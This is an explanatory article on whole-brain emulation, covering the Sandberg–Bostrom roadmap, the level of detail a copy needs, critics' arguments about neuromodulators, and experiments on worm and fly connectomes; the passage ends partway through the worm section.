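# Whole-brain emulation: which parts of human cognition, values and suffering would be copied with the brain's structure

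## What whole-brain emulation is and what a copy could carry over

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a brain into a computer. Researchers would scan one particular brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a software model that works as the brain does, and therefore behaves as its owner would. Popular writing calls this "uploading". In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a report that grew out of a workshop at Oxford University, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out the technical requirements and the definitions that researchers still use. They thought emulation could help brain research, have economic value because brains could be copied, and provide back-up copies of people. Nobody has yet emulated any animal's brain, not even that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons.

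Memories and skills make copying a brain attractive, but a human brain also holds fears, cravings and sometimes pain. A part-by-part copy would include whatever produces those too, unless someone found a way to leave it out.

These parts are mostly neurons, the cells that carry the brain's electrical signals. A human brain has about 86 billion of them, according to *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Schons, the project lead of a 2025 survey of the field. A neuron adds up the signals it receives and, when the total crosses a threshold, fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike travels down a fibre to a synapse, a junction with another neuron, where it makes that neuron more or less likely to fire. Learning changes these connections.

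A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault describes it as a grid of numbers in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. Some versions add a minus sign where the connection suppresses firing. The grid lacks much that a working model needs, including the exact strength of each synapse, the delay it introduces and the electrical properties of each neuron (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*).

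It also lacks most of the brain's chemistry. Neuromodulators are chemical signals, such as dopamine and neuropeptides (small protein-like molecules), that change how whole groups of neurons respond. They are why the same wiring can react differently to the same food before and after a meal. Brains use hundreds of these signals, but according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of them.

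### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computing, where one machine can run another's programs by reproducing its low-level functions. They use "simulation" for a model that reproduces a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail.

For example, suppose a museum turnstile counts visitors on brass wheels and rings a bell at every hundredth. An electronic counter that adds one for each visitor and rings at each hundred emulates the turnstile, although it stores the number in a different form. A timer that rings when the hundredth visitor usually arrives only simulates it. The timer would seem to work on an ordinary day but would ring at the wrong time on a public holiday, when attendance is different.

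In symbols, let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its input and O(t) its output. One rule, f, turns the present state and input into the next state. Another rule, g, reads the output off the state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system has its own state X, its own rule F and its own read-out G. It simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F = f as well. The two systems may store their states differently so long as each state of one translates into exactly one state of the other, which is how a computer could in principle emulate living tissue. The definition excludes a model whose workings differ and whose read-out G has been tuned until the answers come out right. (Sandberg and Bostrom also asked that a simulation's state stay close to the original's.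 Zanichelli and colleagues left that condition out when they restated the definitions.)

A brain emulation probably cannot match the original's outputs exactly, as the strict standard requires. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until the outputs no longer match, and Sandberg and Bostrom cite work showing that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. They therefore suggest a softer standard that requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. Such a copy might choose a different sandwich from the original in the same situation and still be faithful, because the original might have chosen that sandwich too.

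Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text, so it can reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. If someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory itself or report that there was none. The model can't do this because a diary holds far less information than is needed to specify the state of the diarist's brain, and a great many different brains could have produced the same pages.

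The example slightly overstates the emulation's accuracy, since people also invent memories, and a faithful copy would misremember whatever the original misremembers. Telling the two models apart would take many questions about things not in the diary, or an inspection of how each model arrived at its answers.

A project's name does not reliably indicate which kind of model it is building. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026), the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people. One of its methods, functional MRI, measures blood oxygenation and flow and cannot resolve individual neurons. Such a model would be a simulation in the 2008 sense, however well it predicted brain scans.

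### What would count as success

Sandberg and Bostrom arranged the possible achievements in a rough hierarchy.

| Level | Name | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at one size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A three-dimensional, high-resolution scan of the whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list joined, so that every component has its place |
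| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with basic activity typical of the species, such as sleeping and waking states |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The species' full range of behaviour and capacity to learn |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity more like the original brain's than any other brain's, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a human role such as a job; at the limit, acquaintances cannot tell copy from original |
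| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind that the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | The copy is a continuation of the original person |

Levels 1a to 2 are collections of data, and nothing runs until level 3. From level 3 to 6a, the criteria concern activity and behaviour, which outsiders can observe. Sandberg and Bostrom held that no level up to 6a depends on a strong metaphysical assumption. Level 6b depends on multiple realizability, the thesis that the same mental state can occur in physically different things, such as cells and silicon.

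A copy could sleep and wake, learn, remember the original's wedding, do the original's job and pass for the original on the telephone. A person who rejects multiple realizability could accept all of this and still deny that the copy feels anything. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that enough apparent success would be persuasive evidence for multiple realizability, and it might well persuade many people. But a doubter who already accepts that the copy would behave this way would need some further argument to be convinced.

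They wrote that it is not obvious how the three parts of level 6 relate to one another or to the levels below, and they did not claim that the levels form a strict order. Level 6a is an especially loose standard, because a copy missing half its memories might still do the original's job, and so might a good simulation.

### A chess player with a bad back

The hierarchy includes memories and skills, but not what a person cares about, what she cannot stop doing or what hurts. A hypothetical case shows why these need separate treatment. A woman has played tournament chess since childhood and has chronic back pain from an old injury. She also gambles online most nights and has twice tried to quit.

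Her chess skill is part of her cognition, which covers perceiving, remembering, reasoning and learning. Her values are the things she cares about and would endorse on reflection: her daughter, fair play at the board, and a life without gambling. A drive is an inborn source of motivation, such as hunger, pain avoidance or the wish for company, and she shares hers with most people. Her gambling is a compulsion, a repeated urge that she acts on without endorsing it. Suffering is experience that feels bad to the one who has it. It is different from detecting damage and reacting to it, which both happen when a hand jerks back from a hot stove before the burn begins to hurt.

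The gambler's compulsion conflicts with her values. Her bank statements record the gambling but not her wish to stop, so a simulation trained on them would represent her as someone who gambles gladly. A faithful emulation of her brain should carry over both the compulsion and the wish to stop.

These traits may also depend on different features of her brain, so a copy could keep one and lose another. Her knowledge of openings is plausibly stored in the lasting pattern and strength of her synapses, which a good enough scan could capture. Her urge to use the betting site may depend more on dopamine, so a model with accurate wiring but no neuromodulators might preserve her knowledge of openings and lose or distort the urge. Her values are the hardest to locate because they could be spread across memory, emotion and the way she reasons.

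The pain depends partly on the body. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that modellers need to simulate only the brain and some parts of the body to get accurate behaviour. If her pain comes mainly from signals from her injured back, whoever designs the copy's simulated body decides whether the copy receives those signals. If years of pain have changed the brain itself, a healthy simulated back would not relieve the copy's pain.

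All of this is conjecture about one invented case, but it shows a gap in the criteria. A copy without the pain and the gambling could pass level 5, because it would still resemble her more than it resembled anyone else, and 6a, because it would coach chess at least as well as she does. Zanichelli and colleagues address this more directly by listing "personality-defining characteristics" among a model's observable outputs, on a scale from none to a complete profile, although they set aside consciousness and whether a personality would survive copying.

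Copying a brain is a different task from deliberately leaving something out of the copy. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesized that an emulation needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change, but only limited understanding of what each circuit is for. They acknowledged that researchers might know every component and interaction and still not see how these produce consciousness or intelligence. Such researchers could copy the chess player's pain without being able to find it and leave it out.

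### Where the field stands

Emulation requires recording the activity of living brains, mapping their structure, and running models built from both kinds of data. Mapping shows how neurons are connected, and recordings supply much of what a map lacks, such as how fast each neuron fires and what it responds to. Researchers can also check the finished model against the recordings.

Brain mapping has advanced quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Complete maps exist for the worm and the adult fruit fly. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented the newest map in September. It covers more than 166,000 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Within days,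 people online had the map "playing" video games, and Mineault responded by explaining that nobody had uploaded a fly. Maps of mammal brains are still fragments, and the largest dense one from a mouse covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex.

The short summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), from the same project as the long survey, names experimental data as the main barrier to emulation, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Schons describes a 2024 project at Fudan University in China that ran a model with all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed, for about five minutes of brain time. The team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head, so the model did not reproduce any person's actual connections. It also gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

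Recordings of neural activity are the scarcest of those data. No experiment has captured the activity of any animal's whole brain at the resolution of single neurons, though this depends on how much coverage counts as whole. Zanichelli and colleagues require at least 90 percent of the neurons at once, and put the best results at about 80 percent in larval zebrafish and 50 percent in the worm. The final version of their survey, summarised in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, requires 95 percent of neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume, with every spike resolved. By a looser standard, the journalist Cossins could fairly report success in *Fish Brain on Film*, which describes a zebrafish recording that took in "nearly every individual neuron".

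Speed matters as well as coverage. The usual method tracks calcium, which flows into a neuron after it fires, and MIT's *High speed microscopy reveals electrical activity across brain* explains that this is too slow to pick out single spikes. *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) reported a microscope that measures voltage directly, about 200 times a second, across some 85 percent of the fish's brain volume. This is much faster than calcium imaging, but it gave usable signals from only roughly 13,000 to 19,000 of an estimated 78,000 neurons per fish, a quarter or fewer.

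The Allen Institute, a Seattle research organisation where one of the survey's co-authors is an investigator, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years and a human one in a few decades. Those dates depend on what a model must contain to count as an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues require even a "minimal brain emulation" to have a complete and verified connectome, connections that grow and disappear, and several interacting neuromodulator systems. No existing model meets these requirements, and one that did would be only a candidate until its accuracy had been measured. Most existing models leave out neuromodulators altogether, which might matter little for the chess player's knowledge of openings but a great deal for her gambling and her pain.

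## How much detail a copy needs: the 2008 Oxford roadmap and its critics

Whether a copy can do without neuromodulators is part of the wider question of how much detail a model of the brain needs. In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford invited specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology to a two-day workshop on emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom then wrote a roadmap with eleven levels of detail, adapted from a list the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the workshop.

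### Eleven levels of detail

Level 1 is the coarsest. Each level from 4 to 10 includes everything in the level before it and adds finer detail. The last two columns give the roadmap's estimates for a human brain running at natural speed.

| Level | Name | What the model represents | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in early AI | No estimate | No estimate |
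| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the links between them | 0.00003 | No estimate |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Groups of neurons, with activity averaged over time | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual neurons, their spikes and their changing synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each small piece of a neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
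| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | The different forms that each protein can take | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those proteins sit inside the cell | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
| 10 | Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |
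| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | No estimate | No estimate |

One synapse in the chess player's brain helps to connect a position on the board with her usual reply. At level 4, the model stores about eight bytes for that synapse. Half of those bytes identify the neurons it joins, and the rest describe its condition, such as its strength and how far recent firing has temporarily weakened or boosted it.

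At level 5, the model treats each synapse as a compartment, a piece of the neuron small enough to have a single voltage. It stores about ten numbers for each compartment, covering the voltage, the ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane), the amount of calcium inside and the influence of neuromodulators. Level 6 adds about a hundred chemical concentrations, so the model also represents how much dopamine has reached each synapse.

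By level 8 the model includes proteins, and the roadmap allows for about a thousand kinds in ten states each. An enzyme's state depends, for example, on whether it carries a phosphate group, a small chemical tag that cells attach and remove to switch proteins on and off. A synapse that took eight bytes at level 4 now needs around ten thousand numbers.

A scan might not supply even the eight bytes. Some synapses, called "silent" synapses, lack one type of receptor and pass on no signal until stimulation activates them. Sandberg and Bostrom note that they look like working synapses in electron microscope images, so a scanner may have to detect the receptor as well as the shapes of cells.

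In an informal poll at the workshop on how much resolution a human emulation would need, the consensus appeared to be levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum needed to capture what distinguishes one brain from another, but that fully accounting for what ion channels and proteins contribute would probably take level 6 or finer. The roadmap's acknowledgements name only thirteen participants, so four dissenters are a sizeable minority, and everyone in the room had an interest in emulation.

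For levels 4 to 6, the participants agreed on a scan that divides the brain into boxes of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. The thinnest nerve fibres are at most about 50 nanometres across, so a scanner has to resolve much smaller distances to follow them reliably. A human brain of 1.4 litres contains about 10²¹ such boxes.

The computing estimates are rough multiplications. Level 6, for example, assumes 10¹⁶ compartments with 100 substances in each, 1,000 operations to update each quantity and 10,000 updates a second, which gives 10²⁵. (The factors listed for level 4 actually multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the printed total. Sandberg and Bostrom reckoned that a factor of ten shifts the date by only about five years.)

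They also estimated when a million dollars would buy enough processing power for levels 4, 5 and 6. Based on the price trend for supercomputers, the dates were 2019, 2033 and 2044. Based on the trend for ordinary computers, they were 2042, 2068 and 2087. A billion-dollar project could start 11 to 19 years sooner.

Processing power has since become less of a worry than memory and the speed of connections between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single graphics processor can manage the operations but can't hold that much memory. These figures are low largely because they assume one to five compartments per neuron, where the roadmap's level 5 assumed about ten thousand.

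### Scale separation

All of these levels except the last few are useful only if modellers can ignore the finer detail below them. Sandberg and Bostrom call this condition scale separation, meaning that someone can predict what happens at a larger scale without tracking everything at the smaller one. A computer has this property. Its logic depends on electric currents, but an engineer can work out the result of a calculation from the ones and zeros alone. Turbulent water lacks it because small eddies keep altering the large ones.

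In the earlier notation, let x be the full microscopic state of the brain, and f the rule that turns x and the input I into the next state. Let c(x) be the coarser description that a model stores. Scale separation holds at the model's level if there is some rule F such that

c(f(I, x)) ≈ F(I, c(x))

for every state x that the brain is likely to enter. In other words, two brains that look the same to the model must go on looking the same, within some tolerance, however much they differ underneath.

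For example, suppose two synapses have identical voltages, channels and calcium, but one contains more of an activated enzyme. If the enzyme later strengthens that synapse, level 5 is too coarse, because it describes the two synapses identically even though they go on to behave differently. The modeller can add the enzyme as a variable or move the whole model to a finer level.

Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if every level of detail short of atoms left out some causes of the brain's behaviour, because simulating every atom is impractical. They thought the most plausible places to stop were the synapse, where a simple rule might replace the detailed chemistry, and the concentration of a substance, which might replace its individual molecules. They require the chosen level to be sufficient for brain activity and behaviour, but some philosophers doubt that it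 would be sufficient for consciousness.

Moving to a coarser level saves computing power but requires more understanding. A model of every molecule would need enormous computing power but little theory, because the mechanics of molecules are well understood. To replace a brain region with a single unit, a modeller has to know what the region computes.

Brains are noisy, which is a good reason to expect scale separation. Synapses are unreliable, and a synapse can contain so few molecules of some substances that chance affects whether a reaction happens. People still think coherently, so their thinking cannot depend on the exact state of each of these parts. The softer standard therefore requires only that a model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise. For instance, electrical recordings from brain tissue have background noise of tens of microvolts, which suggests that a model gains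 little by tracking voltages much more finely than that.

The standard works less well for errors that all point the same way. When a neuron adds up many inputs, random noise partly cancels, but systematic errors add up. Suppose each of n inputs has independent noise of size σ, and the model makes each input too weak by b. The noise in the total is about σ√n and the error is nb, so the error exceeds the noise once n exceeds (σ/b)². If b is a twentieth of σ, that happens above 400 synapses, and a human neuron has thousands.

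A model that made dopamine's effect slightly too weak everywhere could therefore pass the test at every synapse and still produce a person with noticeably less drive. Learning might correct some errors of this kind. But modellers would have to test both whole circuits and their parts, and compare both the copy's single choices and its typical behaviour with the original's.

### What neuron models usually omit

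The roadmap also lists features of the brain other than signals at synapses, with an informal estimate of how likely an emulation is to need each one.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought it very likely that an emulation would need short-term synaptic adaptation, along with undiscovered neuromodulators, neurotransmitters and ion channels. Scientists already knew of about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators. Sandberg and Bostrom rated the difficulty of adding the unknown ones as minor, since these should resemble the known ones. That looks optimistic, because they also describe modelling all the interactions among neuromodulators as "probably crucial" and "a sizeable challenge".

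They also thought a copy would probably need the spinal cord, which holds some learned control of movement. With a generic cord, the copy's simulated body might be paralysed for months while the brain and cord adapted to each other. Scanning the original's cord would add little work, because it weighs 2.5 percent as much as the brain.

Three more features were "somewhat likely" to be necessary. The first is volume transmission, in which a signalling molecule spreads through the fluid between cells and reaches neurons that have no synapse with its source. Dopamine spreads this way, and simulations suggest that other cells can detect a single release 20 micrometres away. The second is body chemistry, including the nutrients and hormones that lead to hunger and thirst. The third is the growth of new neurons and connections. A copy that runs for only a few days could probably manage without new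 neurons, but one that has to learn over months would need its connections to keep changing.

The roadmap rates glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, as only a "possible" requirement. If they turn out to process information in fine detail, memory demands rise at least tenfold, although glial signals take seconds and so need fewer updates. The roadmap gives the same rating to ephaptic effects, in which the current from one neuron directly changes how easily its neighbours fire. These seem to matter only in a few places, but the roadmap's examples include a group of facial pain syndromes. An emulation that ignored ephaptic effects could perhaps be accurate for most people but inaccurate for a patient with that kind of pain.

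Sandberg and Bostrom considered it very unlikely that a copy would need the brain's exact activity at the moment of scanning, true randomness, analog hardware or quantum computation. On quantum computation, they cite calculations that quantum states in neurons would break down about ten orders of magnitude faster than neural activity takes place.

### Wiring without chemistry

Some enthusiasts hope for a much simpler copy based only on the connectome, the brain's wiring diagram. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, argues that this would leave out a large part of a person's psychology. A wiring diagram omits neuromodulators, which can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts or silence an entire circuit, and hormones such as testosterone, which also affect behaviour. In the worm *C. elegans*, every neuron and synapse is subject to neuromodulation. Drugs can quickly make a person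 sleepy, calm or excited, probably without altering a single connection, so people with the same wiring can be in different psychological states.

Mandelbaum, a philosopher at the City University of New York, thinks this leaves two options. The first, which he calls subneural functionalism, is that the mind depends on what the brain's parts do, but the parts that matter are smaller than neurons. The second is the biological theory of consciousness, which the philosopher Ned Block defends. It holds that experience requires the brain's specific biological machinery.

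One of Block's arguments relies on an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. People glimpsed twelve letters in three rows. When a cue indicated a row after the letters had vanished, they could name three or four letters from that row, whichever it was. Without a cue, they could name only three or four of the twelve. Block infers that they consciously saw all the letters, so experience must be more than information available for report. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out the biological theory.

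He thinks both options are bad for emulation. If subneural functionalism is right, modellers have to record and understand far more than the wiring, perhaps down to individual molecules. If the biological theory is right, a software copy would have no experiences. He adds that such a copy might also have no motives, since wanting seems to involve feeling a certain way. Many philosophers hold that a creature has beliefs only if it also has desires. On that view, the copy would lack beliefs too. It would be a giant calculator, and its makers would not know how to direct it.

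The evidence about chemistry is strong, but it counts against a proposal the Oxford workshop did not make. Level 5 includes neuromodulation and level 6 includes chemical concentrations, so anyone who voted for those levels was already a subneural functionalist. A model can also include detail below the neuron without simulating every molecule. The roadmap estimates that a model of every molecule takes 10¹⁸ times as much processing as level 6, and Mandelbaum gives no evidence that every level of detail between the two would fail.

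His argument about motives depends on why the copy lacks feelings. A model that leaves out dopamine may well sit idle, because dopamine affects what a brain does. But a model that includes all of dopamine's effects would send the same commands to its simulated muscles as the original brain sends to real ones, whether or not it felt anything. It would still go to work, even if philosophers disputed whether it really wanted to. If the missing feelings did change its behaviour, the model would have failed as an emulation, and ordinary tests could reveal that.

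His criticism does apply to a copy made from wiring alone, the part of the brain that laboratories can map most completely. Such a copy could lack the original person's energy or patience, and Mandelbaum points out that people often see these traits as central to who they are.

### Copying parts without understanding them

The economist Robin Hanson, who took part in the Oxford workshop, thinks that emulators will need to understand the brain's parts but not the whole. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), he argues that evolution designed brains to process signals robustly, so the physical variables that carry signals should be fairly well isolated from the far more numerous variables that don't. If this argument for scale separation is right, researchers could emulate a brain without knowing what any circuit is for. They would need a model of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into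 changes of state and outgoing signals, and a scan that shows which cells a particular brain has and how they connect.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's learning and motivation, agrees that the first step is to map a human connectome. He doubts that anyone could turn that map into a working copy without reverse engineering the brain, which means finding out what each circuit does and how.

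The first concerns breastfeeding. While a baby suckles, neurons in the mother's hypothalamus that produce the hormone oxytocin fire together in a burst every few minutes. Each burst releases a pulse of oxytocin into the blood, which makes the breast eject milk. The physiologist Gareth Leng and others spent decades trying to explain how the neurons coordinate. A model that reproduced the bursts from the properties of single cells appeared only in 2008. In the model, the neurons had to release oxytocin and another type of signalling molecule from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks treat as a neuron's inputs, and these chemicals had to spread between cells without synapses.

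These neurons are unusually easy to study, and the researchers knew exactly what behaviour they were trying to reproduce. Someone who only wanted a copy that behaved correctly could have quickly written a rule to release a pulse every few minutes when the baby suckles. But writing that rule requires knowing what the circuit does, and Hanson's method is supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

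Byrnes's second example is taste aversion. An animal that eats an unfamiliar food and then feels sick may avoid that food afterwards. The aversion forms if the sickness comes a few hours after the meal, but not if it comes within seconds or minutes, or days later. In 2015 Adaikkan and Rosenblum described a mechanism that seems to explain the timing. In neurons of the insular cortex, a region involved in taste, a new flavour sets off two molecular processes that begin 15 to 30 minutes later. One lasts until about three hours after the taste and the other until about eight. While active, they can presumably interact with signals of nausea.

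An experimenter who assumed that only the last few seconds mattered to these neurons would find that the same stimulus produced different effects depending on what the animal had eaten that morning, and would have no data to explain the difference. Few people would mind if a copy failed to develop an aversion to bad oysters, but Byrnes suspects that slow chemistry also affects ordinary thought, for example by making an idea considered three hours ago easier to use than one left untouched since yesterday.

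He also questions the assumption that a brain has a few types of component arranged into many different circuits, which would make the components easier to characterise than the circuits. The brain contains many odd components, including three-way synapses in which one of the neurons sends signals through its dendrites. Many receptors set off chains of reactions that can change almost anything about a cell, over almost any length of time. Meanwhile, circuits may have no more than a few thousand distinct functions, because only about 20,000 protein-coding genes have to specify them along with the rest of the body. Characterising the components might therefore be about as much work as characterising the circuits.

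The examples weaken Hanson's case less than they first appear to. The bottom-up oxytocin model eventually worked, and one of its ingredients, volume transmission, was on the roadmap's list of complications. The taste mechanism might not need a level 8 model either, even though it involves changes in protein states. Two extra variables per neuron, one fading after three hours and the other after eight, could be enough.

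Even so, someone has to discover that the neuron needs those two variables. Recordings from the living brain can show that a model is wrong without showing what it lacks, and a recording of a few minutes would not even show that the model is wrong. Byrnes therefore has a strong case that copying parts requires a good deal of knowledge about what the parts do, but he hasn't shown that it requires a theory of every circuit. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", which they say is needed to decide what data to collect and how to test the result, but they expect the amount to fall far short of a full account of the mind.

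### Training a network to act like the brain

A group at a later emulation workshop favoured a cheaper method called "lo-fi uploading", which starts from the brain's inputs and outputs and largely ignores its parts. To copy a mouse, researchers would fill its enclosure with cameras and other sensors and build a virtual version of the enclosure. They would then train an artificial neural network to control a virtual mouse until it behaved like the real one. After doing this for enough mice, they could train a second network to predict the settings of a mouse's control network from a scan of its brain. They could then copy a new mouse by scanning its brain.

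Supporters argue that behaviour indirectly reflects the processes that cause it, so a network trained on enough behaviour should recover some of those processes. But as with the diary, many different mechanisms could fit the recorded behaviour. A network trained on the chess player's behaviour might gamble as she does on an ordinary night but respond quite differently than she would to a treatment for gambling.

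Brain recordings reduce this ambiguity because they show some of what happens between input and output. In a study described by Stanford Medicine (2025), a team under Andreas Tolias trained a model on activity in the visual cortex of mice. The model predicted responses to kinds of visual input absent from its training data, and it could infer anatomical features of individual neurons. This is evidence that activity reveals something about structure, but it comes from one region of the brain, which researchers can record neuron by neuron.

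Human data are much coarser. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presented a model that predicts how the human brain responds to almost any sight or sound. Stanford's Digital Brain Project is broader, with ten planned experimental campaigns that each cover a different area of mental life. In the first, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. According to The Transmitter, private donors are funding the project, and the team plans to collect data for five years. The planned total works out at about 140 hours per participant.

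The team will combine two kinds of scan. Functional MRI locates brain activity to within about a millimetre but is slow to register changes. Magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that active neurons produce, times activity to the millisecond but locates it poorly. In *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute hypothesizes that a model forced to match both kinds of scan and people's behaviour will describe brain activity in finer detail than either scan does. The institute hopes for a resolution that rivals recordings from inside the skull.

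This is an ambitious hope, because a great many patterns of activity in even a small piece of cortex could produce the same signal in a scanner. Zanichelli and colleagues report about 16,000 identified cells in one mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex. Training might help the model choose the likelier patterns, but it is harder to see how it could recover something peculiar to one person that didn't affect her scans or behaviour during those 140 hours, such as a memory that never came up.

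The project's scientists do not claim that it will do this. Its stated goals are to predict brain responses, advance basic research and eventually guide treatment, and the institute plans to train the model across multiple people. In *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026), Daniel Yamins, one of the scientists involved, described the clinical question as where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one. On 11 November the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants. Neuroscientists disagree about whether such models will even help explain how brains work, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026).

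Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick reserves the term "digital twin" for a model that represents one specific individual and stays connected to that person's brain through data, so a model that pools data from 100 people does not yet qualify.

### The 2025 criteria

Zanichelli and colleagues set seven requirements for a "minimal brain emulation". Each is the top of a scale that starts from "pure simulation", and the two ends of each scale are as follows.

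| Feature | Pure simulation | Minimal brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Random or artificial | A complete connectome with verified synapses |
| Neurons covered | A small circuit | Roughly those of the whole body |
| Cell types | One | Many, possibly including non-neuronal cells |
| Capacity to change | None | Full, including connections that grow and disappear |
| Model of each neuron | None specified | Divided into compartments |
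| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback |
| Time resolution | None, or very coarse | Microseconds or finer |

The compartments correspond roughly to level 5 of the roadmap, in the middle of the range the workshop favoured. The new standard is stricter in other respects. For example, the roadmap's level 5 model updates every tenth of a millisecond, which is too slow to meet the 2025 table's requirements. But the table has no column for hormones or protein states, so a model could satisfy it and still lack some of the chemistry that Mandelbaum and Byrnes emphasise.

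Nobody knows the minimum detail a copy needs, so it is a little odd to fix one. Zanichelli and colleagues themselves say that which variables are essential is "a strictly empirical question". They propose to answer it in worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies by collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual animals. Modellers could then find out which data a model needs to match the animal.

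Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a similar test in 2008, which was to build the most detailed model possible and then see how far other models can depart from it before the difference is noticeable. The answer depends on what the experimenters observe. If they compare only ten minutes of a fish's swimming, they could delete from the model a chemical process that takes eight hours and see no difference.

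## The worm and the fly: what known wiring has reproduced so far

The roundworm *C. elegans* still has no accepted emulation, though it ought to be the easiest animal to emulate. It is a millimetre long and usually has 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons, and researchers finished the first map of an adult's whole brain only in 2023. Yet models built from that map have predicted some of the fly's reflexes surprisingly well.

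### The worm

The 1986 diagram took the biologist John White and his colleagues 15 years. They cut worms into thin slices, photographed the slices under an electron microscope and traced each neuron across the prints with coloured pens. They counted about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. The diagram combines slices from five animals, including a larva and a male, so it does not describe any single worm. As many as 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can vary between worms of the same age, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

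OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm, from its ion channels up to its muscles. It has achieved basic crawling. In its published form, signals ran from the simulated neurons to the simulated body but not back, so the model could not respond to its own movements. Researchers had measured the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's ion channels and had to borrow the other values from different species. OpenWorm does not reproduce a living worm's search for food, its memory of which smells came with food, or its sleep-like periods.

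In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured where signals actually travel in the worm's head, whereas a wiring diagram shows only where they could. They engineered worms whose neurons switch on in response to light and glow when active. They held each worm still, activated one neuron at a time for up to half a second with a finely focused laser, and watched the other neurons in the head for 30 seconds. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

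Only 6 percent of these pairs passed a strict statistical test for a reliable response. Directly wired pairs were more likely to pass than unconnected ones, but a large fraction of the directly wired pairs showed a reliable lack of response.

A direct connection between two neurons is a poor guide to the total effect of one on the other, because signals can also take indirect routes. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated every route through the wiring and compared the predictions with their measurements. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one, but overall the simulation was less accurate than guessing the average response every time. The team then had a computer choose the strength of every connection, and whether it excited or suppressed its target, to fit the measurements as well as possible. The fit improved but stayed poor, which suggested that some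 signals were travelling outside the wiring.

To test this, the team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that cannot properly release neuropeptides and similar chemicals into the fluid between cells. Signals in these worms matched the wiring better than signals in ordinary worms, but still not well. One neuron, called RID, has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that activating it would have no effect on three types of neuron. All three types responded strongly in ordinary worms, and weakly or not at all in the mutants. They also carry receptors for neuropeptides that RID produces. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through such chemicals.

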